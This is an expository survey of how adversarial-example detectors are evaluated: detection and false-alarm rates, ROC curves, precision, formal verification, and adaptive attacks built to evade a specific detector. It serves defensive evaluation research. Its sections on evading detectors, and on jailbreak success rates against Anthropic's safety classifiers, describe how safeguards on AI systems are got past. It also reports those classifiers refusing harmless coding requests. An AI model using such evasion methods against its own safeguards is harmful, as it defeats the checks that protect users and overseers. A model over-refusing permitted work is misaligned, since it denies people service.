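# Detection rates, false-alarm rates and verified robustness as measures of adversarial detectors

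## What an adversarial detector does and how it can fail

An adversarial detector is a program that checks the inputs to a classifier and flags the ones that someone appears to have altered to make the classifier err. The classifier is usually a neural network that sorts images into categories, and the alterations are usually too slight for a person to notice. A system can refuse a flagged input or call for human help. Researchers have proposed dozens of detectors since about 2017. Most researchers evaluate a detector by running it on a test set of attacked and normal inputs and counting its mistakes. A few instead try to prove whether any input close to a normal one can be misclassified without being flagged. Some detectors do well under one method and badly under the other.

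### Adversarial examples

The base classifier is the model that a detector protects. A clean input is one that nobody has altered to cause an error, and an adversarial example is a slightly altered version of a clean input that the base classifier gets wrong. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses a stricter definition in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which requires that the attacker can make the classifier assign any class they choose. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) call adversarial examples "targeted" under the stricter definition and "untargeted" under the looser one. The looser definition matters more for a detector, because letting through an altered input that gets any wrong label is a failure.

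The problem is older than modern image recognition. NIST traces adversarial examples against simple spam filters to 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to produce them for neural networks. Their method uses the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that most increases the classifier's error. The fast gradient sign method, a later and very cheap attack, takes a single step in that direction:

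x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ℓ(x, y))

Here x is the clean image, y is its correct label, ℓ is the classifier's error, and ε is the amount added to or subtracted from each pixel. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps, adjusting the direction as they go.

A network can be accurate on ordinary images and still have this weakness. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined a network that labelled 94.78% of clean test photographs correctly, but none correctly under an attack that could change each colour value by up to about 3% of its range. They consider adversarial examples an unsolved problem after more than a decade of work.

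### Distance and radius

"Slightly altered" needs a number. If δ is the list of changes to the pixels, the two usual measures of its size are

- the largest change to any pixel, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, which the literature also calls the Chebyshev or L∞ distance;
- the Euclidean distance, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), or L2, which adds up the changes across the whole image.

The radius ε is the largest change to an input x that the researcher considers, measured in a distance of their choice. An adversarial example within radius ε is a point x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that the base classifier mislabels.

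The same radius allows different changes to an image under the largest-pixel distance and the Euclidean distance. Suppose a greyscale image of a handwritten digit is 28 pixels by 28, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.002 gives a largest-pixel distance of 0.002 and a Euclidean distance of 0.002 × √784 = 0.056. Shifting only one pixel by 0.056 gives the same Euclidean distance, but the largest-pixel distance is now 0.056, which is 28 times as large. A radius is therefore meaningless unless the distance is stated, and a detector that is robust under one distance may fail under the other.

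Typical radii vary widely. Salvatore and colleagues use the customary largest-pixel radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. In the master's thesis *Evaluating Adversarial Attack Detectors using Formal Verification Methods* (Radboud University, 2021), Joosse uses a radius of 0.002 for handwritten digits. That is about half of one brightness step in an ordinary 256-level image file, and the altered digit is barely distinguishable from the original.

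Researchers choose a small radius because they assume that no change within it alters what the picture shows. An altered "6" within 0.002 of a clean "6" is still a "6", so any other label is an error. The assumption is safe at 0.002 but gets weaker as the radius grows, and the distance between pixels is only a rough measure of what people notice.

### Where the detector sits

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector as a third party beside the classifier that rejects adversarial inputs and lets clean ones pass. Detection is a more modest aim than classifying adversarial examples correctly, because the detector does not have to recover the right label. When Carlini and Wagner surveyed the field in 2017, they found no defence that classified adversarial examples correctly, and they saw the turn to detection as a response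 to that difficulty.

An adversarial detector can work from the raw pixels, the classifier's hidden activations or its final scores. A neural network classifier computes its answer in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple function to the results. The hidden activations are the outputs of the middle layers. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. A detector that uses these scores might flag an input simply because the classifier's confidence is unusually low. *GraphRectify* (2026) still divides much of the field into detectors that use the final output and detectors that use earlier layers.

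*RAID* (Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz, 2020) argues that hidden activations can help detect adversarial examples. An adversarial example changes the network's answer, so the numbers in the last layer must differ from those for the clean image, which requires some numbers in earlier layers to differ too. The detector records the activations of selected neurons and passes them to a second, simpler classifier. The argument establishes that the activations for an altered "6" differ from those for the original "6", but a detector in use never has the original to compare with. It has to separate an altered "6" that the network calls a "7" from unaltered images of sevens, and only experiments can show whether the activations make that possible.

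Most detectors compute a score and then use it to reach a verdict. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave the base classifier unchanged and train a second network, called a verifier, on the same images and on attacks against both networks. The suspicion score is one minus the probability that the verifier assigns to the class the base classifier picked. The system rejects an input if its score reaches a threshold. They set the thresholds using only clean images, 95% of which score below the threshold, so about 5% of clean inputs should cause a false alarm. On new test images from three collections, the false-alarm rate was between 5.1% and 5.6%.

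*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a detector for models that handle both images and text, and follows the same procedure with an example target of 2%. The paper's reason is that nobody knows in advance what the attacks will look like, whereas clean images are easy to collect. So a designer can fix the false-alarm rate fairly precisely beforehand, but can't know what share of attacks the detector will catch. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more honest inputs.

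### Two designs from 2017

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small network, the detector, to a hidden layer of a base classifier. The detector estimates the probability that an input is adversarial. They first trained the classifier as usual, then ran an attack on every training image to make one altered copy of each. They then froze the classifier and trained the detector to tell originals from copies. Against most attacks, the detector worked best when attached to a middle layer. They suggested that a face-recognition system, for instance, could ask a person to step in when the detector flagged an input.

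SafetyNet (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) also uses activations from inside the base classifier, but it uses those from the late layers and records only whether each one exceeds a threshold. In Joosse's example, a threshold of 0.43 turns the activations (0.2, 0, 0.6, 3.21, 0.3) into the code (0, 0, 1, 1, 0). A support vector machine, a type of classifier, then compares this code with codes from training and labels the input as natural or adversarial.

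The code is deliberately coarse because an attacker who knows about a detector will want to follow its gradient, as an ordinary attack follows the classifier's. The small network of Metzen and colleagues has a smooth gradient, but a code of zeros and ones stays the same under most tiny changes to the image, which leaves the attacker almost no gradient to follow. Lu and colleagues therefore distinguished attacks that only fool the classifier from attacks that also get past the detector. The second kind, built against the classifier and this particular detector together, is a direct attack, which the literature usually calls "adaptive". Neither design proved safe from direct attacks. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they examined, including the one from Metzen's group, and *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) produced adversarial examples for handwritten digits that got past SafetyNet.

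### Four outcomes and the rates they give

A detector labels each input as adversarial or clean, and each input in a test set is actually one or the other. A confusion matrix is a table that counts the inputs in each of the four combinations. The counts below are invented, for a test set of 1,000 adversarial examples and 1,000 clean inputs.

| | Adversarial examples | Clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
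| Detector flags | 950 (true positives) | 40 (false positives) |
| Detector passes | 50 (false negatives) | 960 (true negatives) |

The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share that it doesn't. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Accuracy is the share of all inputs in the test set that it classifies correctly. If a detector flags 950 of 1,000 adversarial examples and 40 of 1,000 clean inputs, its detection rate is 95%, its miss rate is 5%, its false-alarm rate is 4%, and its accuracy is (950 + 960) / 2,000, or 95.5%.

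Accuracy is the easiest of these figures to misread because it depends on the proportion of adversarial examples in the test set. If the test set had held 100 adversarial examples and 1,900 clean inputs, a program that never flagged anything would score 95% while missing every attack. Joosse recommends accuracy only where the two groups are equal in size, and adds that the two kinds of mistake are seldom equally serious. In a security system, rejecting some customers may be acceptable while missing any attack is not.

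Results from different papers are also hard to compare because researchers do not all count the same things. Aldahdooh and colleagues define the detection rate over successful attacks only, and Eniser and colleagues likewise discard altered images that the classifier still gets right. Metzen and colleagues report "detectability", which is accuracy on a set of half originals and half altered copies, where guessing would score 50%. In their main tests, the set includes copies that failed to fool the classifier. Their figure of more than 90% against the most damaging attacks is therefore not a detection rate.

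The base classifier gets some clean inputs wrong, which complicates the counting of false alarms. Lu and colleagues tested SafetyNet on a classifier that judges whether a photograph with a depth map shows a real scene. They used a pair of detectors and counted an input as flagged if either one flagged it. The pair flagged 83% to 90% of attacked inputs and 13% to 19% of natural ones. It flagged about a fifth of the natural fakes that the classifier had wrongly accepted as real. Those flags are false alarms by the definition above, even though each one stopped an error. Many experimenters avoid this problem by testing only on images that the base classifier labels correctly before the attack.

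### A sample of attacks, or every point

All of these rates describe a particular test set of attacks. A typical attack turns each clean image into one altered image, so the test set contains only one point from that image's neighbourhood. Even if each pixel of a 784-pixel digit could only stay the same, rise by 0.002 or fall by 0.002, there would be 3⁷⁸⁴ versions of the digit, or about 10³⁷⁴. A detector that flags the one version the attack produced may still miss others. Salvatore and colleagues similarly argue that testing a classifier without a detector against known attacks gives only an upper limit on its robustness, because someone may yet find a stronger attack.

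A proof covers every point in the neighbourhood of an input. For small networks, a program called a solver can take one clean input and one radius and either find a point within that radius that the base classifier mislabels and the detector passes, or prove that no such point exists. The answer does not depend on which attacks have been invented so far, but it holds only within that radius. The computation required also grows quickly, which NIST names as the main limitation of formal verification.

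A detector can do very well on a test set and still do badly when its robustness is checked by proof. Joosse trained a detector that scored an accuracy of 0.9999 on its test set, but a solver found undetected adversarial examples within 0.002 of each of the 200 clean inputs it checked. Across the nine detectors in Joosse's thesis, those that missed fewer attacks in the test set tended to have undetected errors near more of the clean inputs, so ranking the detectors by miss rate would nearly reverse their ranking by verified robustness.

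## The case for measured detection and false-alarm rates

Researchers usually score a detector by counting its mistakes on a test set, and this works on a system of any size. The experimenter needs attacked and clean inputs and the detector's output for each, but not the network's weights. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, could therefore test Hive, a commercial service that identifies AI-generated images, without knowing how it works.

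A proof also needs a radius, which is hard to choose for some kinds of input. Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, point out that readers usually notice even a small change to a text, and that replacing one word can change its meaning. A researcher can still collect attacked texts and count how many the detector flags.

Operators can also use measured rates to predict how a detector will perform in use. A company that screens a million legitimate inputs a day at a false-alarm rate of 1% will wrongly reject about 10,000 of them. Scores based only on misses don't include these false alarms, so a detector that flags every input would have a perfect miss rate and a perfect verified miss score despite being useless.

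### Thresholds and the ROC curve

A detector flags an input if its suspicion score reaches the threshold, so each threshold gives its own pair of rates. Suppose four clean inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and four adversarial examples score 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Three possible thresholds give these rates:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
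| 0.25 | 100% | 50% |

The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, plots such pairs for every possible threshold, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical. The area under the curve, or AUC, reduces it to one number. If D(f) is the detection rate at false-alarm rate f, then

AUC = ∫₀¹ D(f) df

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean input. If the adversarial example has the higher score in 13 of 16 possible pairs, the AUC is 0.81. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

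Mavali and colleagues use the AUC as their main measure because it lets them compare detectors without choosing a threshold. But a detector in use has a threshold, and the AUC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, most of which no operator would accept. If the limit is 1%, only the part of the curve up to that rate matters, and it contributes at most 0.01 to the AUC. A detector that caught no attacks at false-alarm rates up to 1%, and all of them beyond that, would have an AUC of 0.99.

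Colombo and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in real detectors. They used nine attacks that alter characters or words against news-topic and review-sentiment classifiers built on the language models BERT and RoBERTa. Their own detector, LAROUSSE, measures how typical a text's hidden activations are compared with those of training texts in the class the classifier picked. It had the best average AUC, 0.934 on RoBERTa. But with the threshold set to catch 90% of attacks, it also flagged 29% of clean texts on average.

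An older detector in the same experiments had almost the same AUC on RoBERTa whether it used the last hidden layer (0.899) or the final class scores (0.900). But at 90% detection, its average false-alarm rate was 44% with the hidden layer and 32% with the class scores.

### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

Colombo and colleagues fixed the detection rate and reported the false-alarm rate. Many other authors fix the false-alarm rate and report the detection rate, which suits an operator who knows how many legitimate inputs the system can tolerate rejecting. Mavali and colleagues report the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, alongside the AUC. In *PASA*, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) report it at false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

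PASA is a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures the changes in the classifier's scores and in the importance of each pixel to its answer. Bhusal and colleagues compared it with MagNet, which reconstructs each image and flags those it reconstructs badly. In one test, which used Carlini and Wagner's attack on a network trained on CIFAR-10, PASA had the higher AUC, 0.82 against 0.71. But with thresholds set for 1% false alarms, PASA caught only 6.8% of the attacks, while MagNet caught 26.4%. At 10% false alarms, PASA caught 42.1% and MagNet 90.4%.

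MagNet's figures can't all be right as labelled. Detection never falls as the false-alarm rate rises, so a detector that catches 90.4% of attacks at a 10% false-alarm rate must have an AUC of at least 0.9 × 0.904, or 0.81, but MagNet's was 0.71. If its detection rate and AUC describe the same images, its real false-alarm rate at that threshold was above 20%.

The likely explanation is that Bhusal and colleagues chose each threshold on one set of clean images and then used it on another. They warn that the false-alarm rate is unlikely to stay the same across the two, and say that MagNet's high detection rate on this network came with many false alarms. A detection rate "at 10% false alarms" is therefore hard to interpret unless the author also reports the false-alarm rate on the test images.

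### Precision when attacks are rare

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are really attacks. It depends on the detection rate D, the false-alarm rate F and the base rate π, which is the share of all inputs that are attacks:

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks, has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and receives one attack in every 10,000 inputs. A million inputs then contain 100 attacks, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean inputs. Of the 10,098 flagged inputs, 99 are attacks, a precision of about 1%, so a person who checks them will find about a hundred clean inputs for each attack.

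Catching all 100 attacks would raise the precision only from 0.98% to 0.99%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 9%, and cutting it to 0.01% would raise it to about 50%. When attacks are rare, whether anyone can act on a flag depends largely on the false-alarm rate, which a score based only on misses does not measure.

Precision measured on a test set can also be misleading. In *KoALA*, Li and Shoukry (2025) report a precision of 94% for one version of their detector on CIFAR-10, where half of the test images were attacked. They counted 81% of the attacked images as detected and 5.2% of the clean ones as false positives. If only one input in 10,000 were attacked, the same two rates would give a precision below 0.2%.

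### What counts as a detected attack

KoALA replaces the last layer of a classifier. It compares the activations for an image with the average activations for each class, using two measures of distance. If the nearest class is the same under both measures, KoALA gives that class as the answer. Otherwise, it flags the image.

Li and Shoukry count an attacked image as a true positive if their detector, KoALA, either flags it or passes it and classifies it correctly. In one test, they attacked 5,000 images with changes of up to 2/255 per colour value, and KoALA passed and misclassified 965 of them. Counting the other 4,035 as true positives gives a rate of 81%, but an unknown number of them were never flagged.

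There is a sensible argument for this rule, which Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, had already made. An attack on a working system succeeds only if it both changes the classifier's answer and escapes detection, and an ordinary ROC curve gives the system no credit when the attack fails to change the answer. They proposed a "joint success rate", the share of attempted attacks that do both. The detection figure for KoALA is one minus this rate. (Malinin and Gales call clean inputs "positive", so their "false positive" is a missed attack.)

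Colombo and colleagues, like Aldahdooh and colleagues, count only attacks that fooled the classifier. The choice can change the result a great deal, as these invented counts for 1,000 attacked images show:

| | Classifier wrong | Classifier right |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags | 500 | 200 |
| Detector passes | 100 | 200 |

The detector flags 700 of the 1,000 images, or 70%. Of the 600 that fooled the classifier, it flags 500, or 83%, which is the detection rate as defined earlier. KoALA's rule adds to the 700 flagged images the 200 that the detector passed and the classifier got right, which gives 90%. A reader who saw only these three percentages could easily think they came from three different detectors.

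KoALA's rule measures the whole system, so it can make the detector look better than it is. Before any changes, Li and Shoukry's network labelled 45.5% of images correctly under the same kind of attack, so a detector that never flagged anything would have scored about 45% on that network.

The rule also counts a clean image as a false positive if KoALA passes but misclassifies it, so KoALA actually flagged at most 5.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection with more categories, the same version "detected" 85% of attacked images but flagged or misclassified 44% of clean ones.

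### Rates for language-model classifiers

Developers of large language models use the same kinds of measurement for classifiers that block jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give answers its developer has forbidden. An input classifier reads the prompt, and an output classifier reads the model's reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic chose the thresholds for such a pair. The researchers tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false alarms. Under one limit, refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

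Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* reports a test on 5,000 conversations from the company's chat service, in which the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 conversations, and the announcement says the rise was not statistically significant. In automated tests, the classifiers reduced the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The model refused some of the attempts by itself, so the 4.4% is not the classifiers' miss rate. If the model behaved the same way in both tests, about 5% of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have worked still got through.

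Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested newer Anthropic systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. These systems use exchange classifiers, which read the reply together with the prompt, so the results do not describe input classifiers alone. The researchers set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then compared how many jailbreaks got past. About 1.4% succeeded against the best version of a probe, a classifier that reads the language model's hidden activations and needs very little compute.

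They also measured refusals on real traffic and paid people to look for jailbreaks. A "high-risk" jailbreak had to get detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Real queries refused | High-risk jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
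| Probe followed by an exchange classifier | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The refusal rates are more informative than the jailbreak counts, because one, two and five discoveries are too few to rank the last three systems. The final system's refusal rate of about 0.05% is an upper limit on its false-alarm rate, since some of the refused queries may have been real attacks. Calculating its precision also requires knowing how common attacks are. If one query in 10,000 were an attack and the system caught 99% of them, about one refusal in five would be justified.

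How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens to the flagged query. In the final system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the probe sends about 5.5% of queries to a second classifier, which clears nearly all of them. One reason the paper gives for using two stages is that the first can raise many more false alarms, because they do not lead directly to refusals.

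The rate of flags also depends on whether it is counted per query or per session. Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in 2026, handed some flagged requests to a weaker model. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* cites an early figure from Anthropic that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That sounds far worse than 0.05% of queries, but a session can contain many queries. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, a session of 100 queries would have a 4.9% chance of at least one flag.

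An average false-alarm rate can also hide differences between users. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so a programmer could meet many more false alarms than the average suggests. Anthropic also takes false-alarm rates into account in its billing. According to a support page, it charges for requests blocked before any reply only in the three categories where those rates were lowest as of September 2026.

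### Attacks outside the test set

The main objection to measured rates is that a detection rate applies only to the attacks in the test set. Mavali and colleagues studied four detectors of AI-generated images, whose average AUC on unaltered images was 0.875. An attack that changed each colour value by at most 8/255 reduced that average to about zero. This is much worse than guessing, since the detectors ranked nearly every pair of real and generated images the wrong way round. The attack was prepared on other networks, without access to the detectors' internals.

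Detection rates can differ greatly even between similar attacks. Bhusal and colleagues tested PASA on handwritten digits with two attacks, PGD and BIM. Both take many small steps along the gradient, but PGD starts from a random point near the image and, in these tests, took more steps. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms and an attack radius of 8/255, PASA caught 100% of the PGD attacks and 3% of the BIM attacks, so testing with PGD alone would have missed its weakness against BIM.

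The usual reply is to test with many attacks and to keep some of them out of the detector's design. Using many attacks exposes weaknesses that a single attack would miss. Colombo and colleagues tested nine attacks on one collection of film reviews. At 90% detection, the false-alarm rate ranged from under 10% for the easiest attack to over 70% for the hardest. An attacker can choose the method that works best, so the detector's worst result matters more for security than its average.

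Keeping attacks out of a detector's design is difficult. PASA's thresholds come only from clean images, but its designers chose the amount of noise by checking how well the detector caught attacked images, so not every attack is new to it. Cunningham and colleagues separated training and test attacks more strictly when they compared classifiers. Their test set of about 7,000 jailbreak attempts came only from people whose attempts had never been used in training, so a classifier could not do well just by recognising the habits of someone it had trained on.

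Testing a detector on attacks held out of its training shows whether it has learned more than the peculiarities of its training attacks. The test gives a fair estimate of the detection rate for future attacks that resemble the held-out ones, but none for a direct attack built after the detector is finished. An operator can at least keep measuring the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues' results depended heavily on who was attacking. In the paid search, nobody found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the system with two exchange classifiers. Experts outside that programme later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

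## The case for testing each detector against attacks aimed at it

Tests with held-out attacks don't measure how well a detector will do against someone who has studied it. Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and other security researchers think a detection rate is evidence of security only if it was measured against the strongest attack that anyone can build against that particular detector.

The choice of attack can change a detector's results almost completely. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) describe a detector that looks for inconsistencies between the layers of the base classifier. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, and set the threshold to flag 5% of clean images. The table gives the share of attacked images that the detector flagged or the classifier still labelled correctly.

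| Attack | Flagged or labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| PGD, aimed at the classifier only | 99.3% |
| SimBA, aimed at the classifier only | 97.6% |
| Orthogonal-PGD, aimed at both | 33.7% |
| PGD, aimed at both (three versions) | 20.7% to 23.4% |

Someone who saw only the 99.3% figure would conclude that this detector stops nearly every attack. Results for the direct attacks also differ by at least 10 points, so a designer who had tried only Orthogonal-PGD would still have overestimated the detector.

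### The attacker moves second

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, set out the reasoning as it applies to defences in general, meaning any method of making a classifier harder to attack. A designer who calls a detector robust is claiming that no attack within certain limits can get past it. One successful attack refutes this claim. Failed attacks can never prove it, and they support it only to the extent that the attackers knew how the detector worked and tried hard to beat it.

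Standard attacks don't meet that requirement, even if they worked well against earlier defences. Researchers tuned them on older designs, and a new design may stop them for reasons that have little to do with robustness. For example, an attack that follows the gradient may fail against SafetyNet's code of zeros and ones even though adversarial examples still exist.

Carlini and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how the detector works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a small secret, such as a key, is public. The secret must be easy to replace, and nobody should be able to work it out by querying the system. Fresh random noise for each input meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the network's output doesn't, because an attacker can recover it by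 comparing the outputs with the expected ones.

Testing against informed attackers is safer because a detector that withstands them will also withstand uninformed ones, while the reverse doesn't hold. An operator may object that most real attackers know nothing about the detector, and that ordinary test sets represent them well enough. Carlini and Wagner did include uninformed attackers in their 2017 survey, but Carlini and colleagues say this was only to show that some detectors failed even against them, and that Carlini and Wagner now regret not making this explicit. I think the uninformed attacker's success rate can still be useful to an operator who faces mostly such attackers.

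The argument also applies outside security. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of triggering a failure. An attacker who searches for failures can find them far sooner. If a determined search finds none, one is unlikely to occur by chance.

Attackers also have to follow rules. A designer has to state the distance measure and radius within which the detector should work, and Carlini and colleagues count an attack as a break only if it stays within that radius.

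### Worst case and average

Carlini's main example of a bad evaluation is DEEPSEC, a benchmark that Ling and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2019. Its project page, *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, lists 16 attacks and 13 defences. Carlini's first objection, in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (2019), is that Ling and colleagues built their attacks against an undefended network and then replayed them on the defended ones. He compares this to judging one cipher by a technique designed to break another.

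His second objection is that they ranked defences by their average result over all attacks. On CIFAR-10, earlier direct attacks had shown the defence with the best average to be weaker than a rival under every distance. The averages also mixed attacks that use different distances. A score of 60% means that an attacker who picks a distance at random, and then an attack at random, fails 60% of the time, but real attackers use whatever works.

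Even the result of the single best attack can be too favourable, because different attacks may succeed on different images. Suppose three attacks each get past a detector on 10 of 100 images:

| | Average over attacks | Best single attack | Images on which any attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three succeed on the same 10 images | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Each succeeds on a different 10 images | 10% | 10% | 30% |

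An attacker who can try all three will succeed on 30 images in the second case, and neither the average nor the best single attack reveals it. In symbols, let m(x, a) be 1 if attack a turns image x into an undetected error, and 0 otherwise. Then, for any set of images and attacks,

meanₓ,ₐ m(x, a) ≤ maxₐ meanₓ m(x, a) ≤ meanₓ maxₐ m(x, a)

The right-hand figure takes the worst result for each image before averaging over images. Carlini and colleagues define worst-case loss in the same order, but they take the worst result over every point within the radius. A list of attacks doesn't cover every point, so it can only give a lower limit on the true figure.

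In an unfinished draft of his critique, Carlini objected to how Ling and colleagues evaluated detectors, but he left this objection out of the final version. They adjusted each detector's threshold separately for each attack to make the false-alarm rates similar, whereas a real operator has to choose the threshold before knowing which attack will come. The false-alarm rates still ranged from 1.5% to 9.0%, so the detection rates were not comparable and their average is hard to interpret.

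### What a failed attack shows

An attack can fail because the defence is robust or because the attack is weak. Carlini found a weak attack in DEEPSEC, whose version of the fast gradient sign method fooled a digit classifier on 30.4% of images. His own version fooled the same network on 66%.

Designers who test against direct attacks can make the same mistake. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported that the share of new defences tested against such attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to nearly all. They then re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which the designers had already attacked directly, and defeated every one. Two of these systems included detectors. With changes of up to 8/255, the accuracy of Roth and colleagues' system fell to 0% and that of Li and colleagues' system fell to 1%. The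 thirteen were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how many defences fail overall.

No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate the process. This is a drawback of using direct attacks as a measure. One detector may score better than another because its attackers were less skilled or gave up sooner.

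Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a way to check the attack. Their binarization test plants errors in a network and measures how often the attack finds them. For each clean image, the experimenter follows these steps:

1. Keep every layer of the classifier except the last.
2. Draw random altered versions of the image, some well inside the radius and at least one exactly at the radius.
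3. Train a new last layer that gives one label to the clean image and the versions well inside the radius, and another label to those at the radius. Skip the image if no such layer separates them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on this new two-class network.

The versions at the radius now have a different label from the clean image, so at least one adversarial example must exist. The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds one, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also try random guessing. If it finds adversarial examples about as often as the attack does, the planted examples were too easy to find, and a high score is only weak evidence that the attack is effective.

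A detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the experimenter plants only points that the detector does not flag, so the attack has to change the label without being flagged. But the detector may flag almost nothing near the image in this artificial task, and then an attack that ignores the detector can still score well. The inverted version therefore reverses the detector's decisions and plants points that it originally flagged. An attack that takes the detector into account should score well on both versions.

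Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, three of them detectors. Eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. One of the two was a detector by Yang and colleagues. The attack in its original evaluation scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A stronger attack scored 0.99 and cut the system's accuracy under attack from 99% to below 12%.

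A low score shows that an evaluation is poor evidence, but the defence might still be robust. A high score doesn't guarantee a sound evaluation, since two faulty ones passed. In one, the designers had given a working attack the classifier's predicted labels instead of the correct ones, so the attack sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, random guessing found more than 75% of the planted errors. All thirteen defences were weaker than their designers had reported, so the study can't show how the test would score a good evaluation of a robust defence.

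Four of the stronger attacks also failed the test, although they had broken the defences. Their successes still count, because anyone can check that an adversarial example works. Only a claim that rests on an attack's failure needs evidence that the attack was strong.

### Five detectors under direct attack

Many papers on new detectors now include direct attacks, such as *GraphRectify* and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026). In November 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four older detectors as well as their own, using each detector's suspicion score.

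Their verifier, the second network that checks the base classifier's answer, starts as a copy of that classifier. They then train it to give the original label to images altered to fool both networks. They make these images harder with "activation signatures", which record the activations that best separate genuine members of a class from adversarial examples aimed at that class. They use the signatures only during training.

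The experiments used CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (photographs in ten categories), with the system trained three times on each. Every test contained 1,000 attacked images that the base classifier had labelled correctly before the attack and put into the attacker's chosen class afterwards. The table gives the average results for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255.

| Detector | AUC | Detection at 5% false alarms | Attacks passed |
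|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 79.1% | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 3.0% | 0.0% | 98.0% |
| Energy, computed from all class scores | 1.9% | 0.6% | 99.3% |
| Confidence in the top class | 2.7% | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Distance from typical activations | 0.6% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The verifier's detection rate and the share of attacks it let through don't add up to 100%, because the last column uses a separate threshold for each class. AUCs close to zero mean the older detectors gave the attacked images lower suspicion scores than nearly all the clean ones. On SVHN and STL-10, the same four detectors let through at least 97% of attacks.

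The verifier did much worse on CIFAR-10 against an attack with a Euclidean radius of 3.0. Its AUC was 64.5%, which is better than guessing, but at a 5% false-alarm rate it caught only 2.7% of the attacks, so it flagged a smaller share of attacked images than of clean ones. One likely reason is that an attacker only has to bring the suspicion score below the threshold. Attacked images that score just below it look more suspicious than most clean images, which raises the AUC, but they still pass. The detection rate also varied by dataset, with 2.4% on SVHN and 62.0% on STL-10.

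Most of the verifier's advantage comes from training against direct attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed this training in one CIFAR-10 experiment, the share of attacks that got past the verifier rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. The signatures did not help detection. Without them, the verifier let through 51.1% of attacks instead of 57.2%, though it was less accurate on clean images.

Even 57.2% is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because each attack aimed at one chosen class. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could try all nine wrong classes and keep one that gets past the detector.

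### Robust risk with detection

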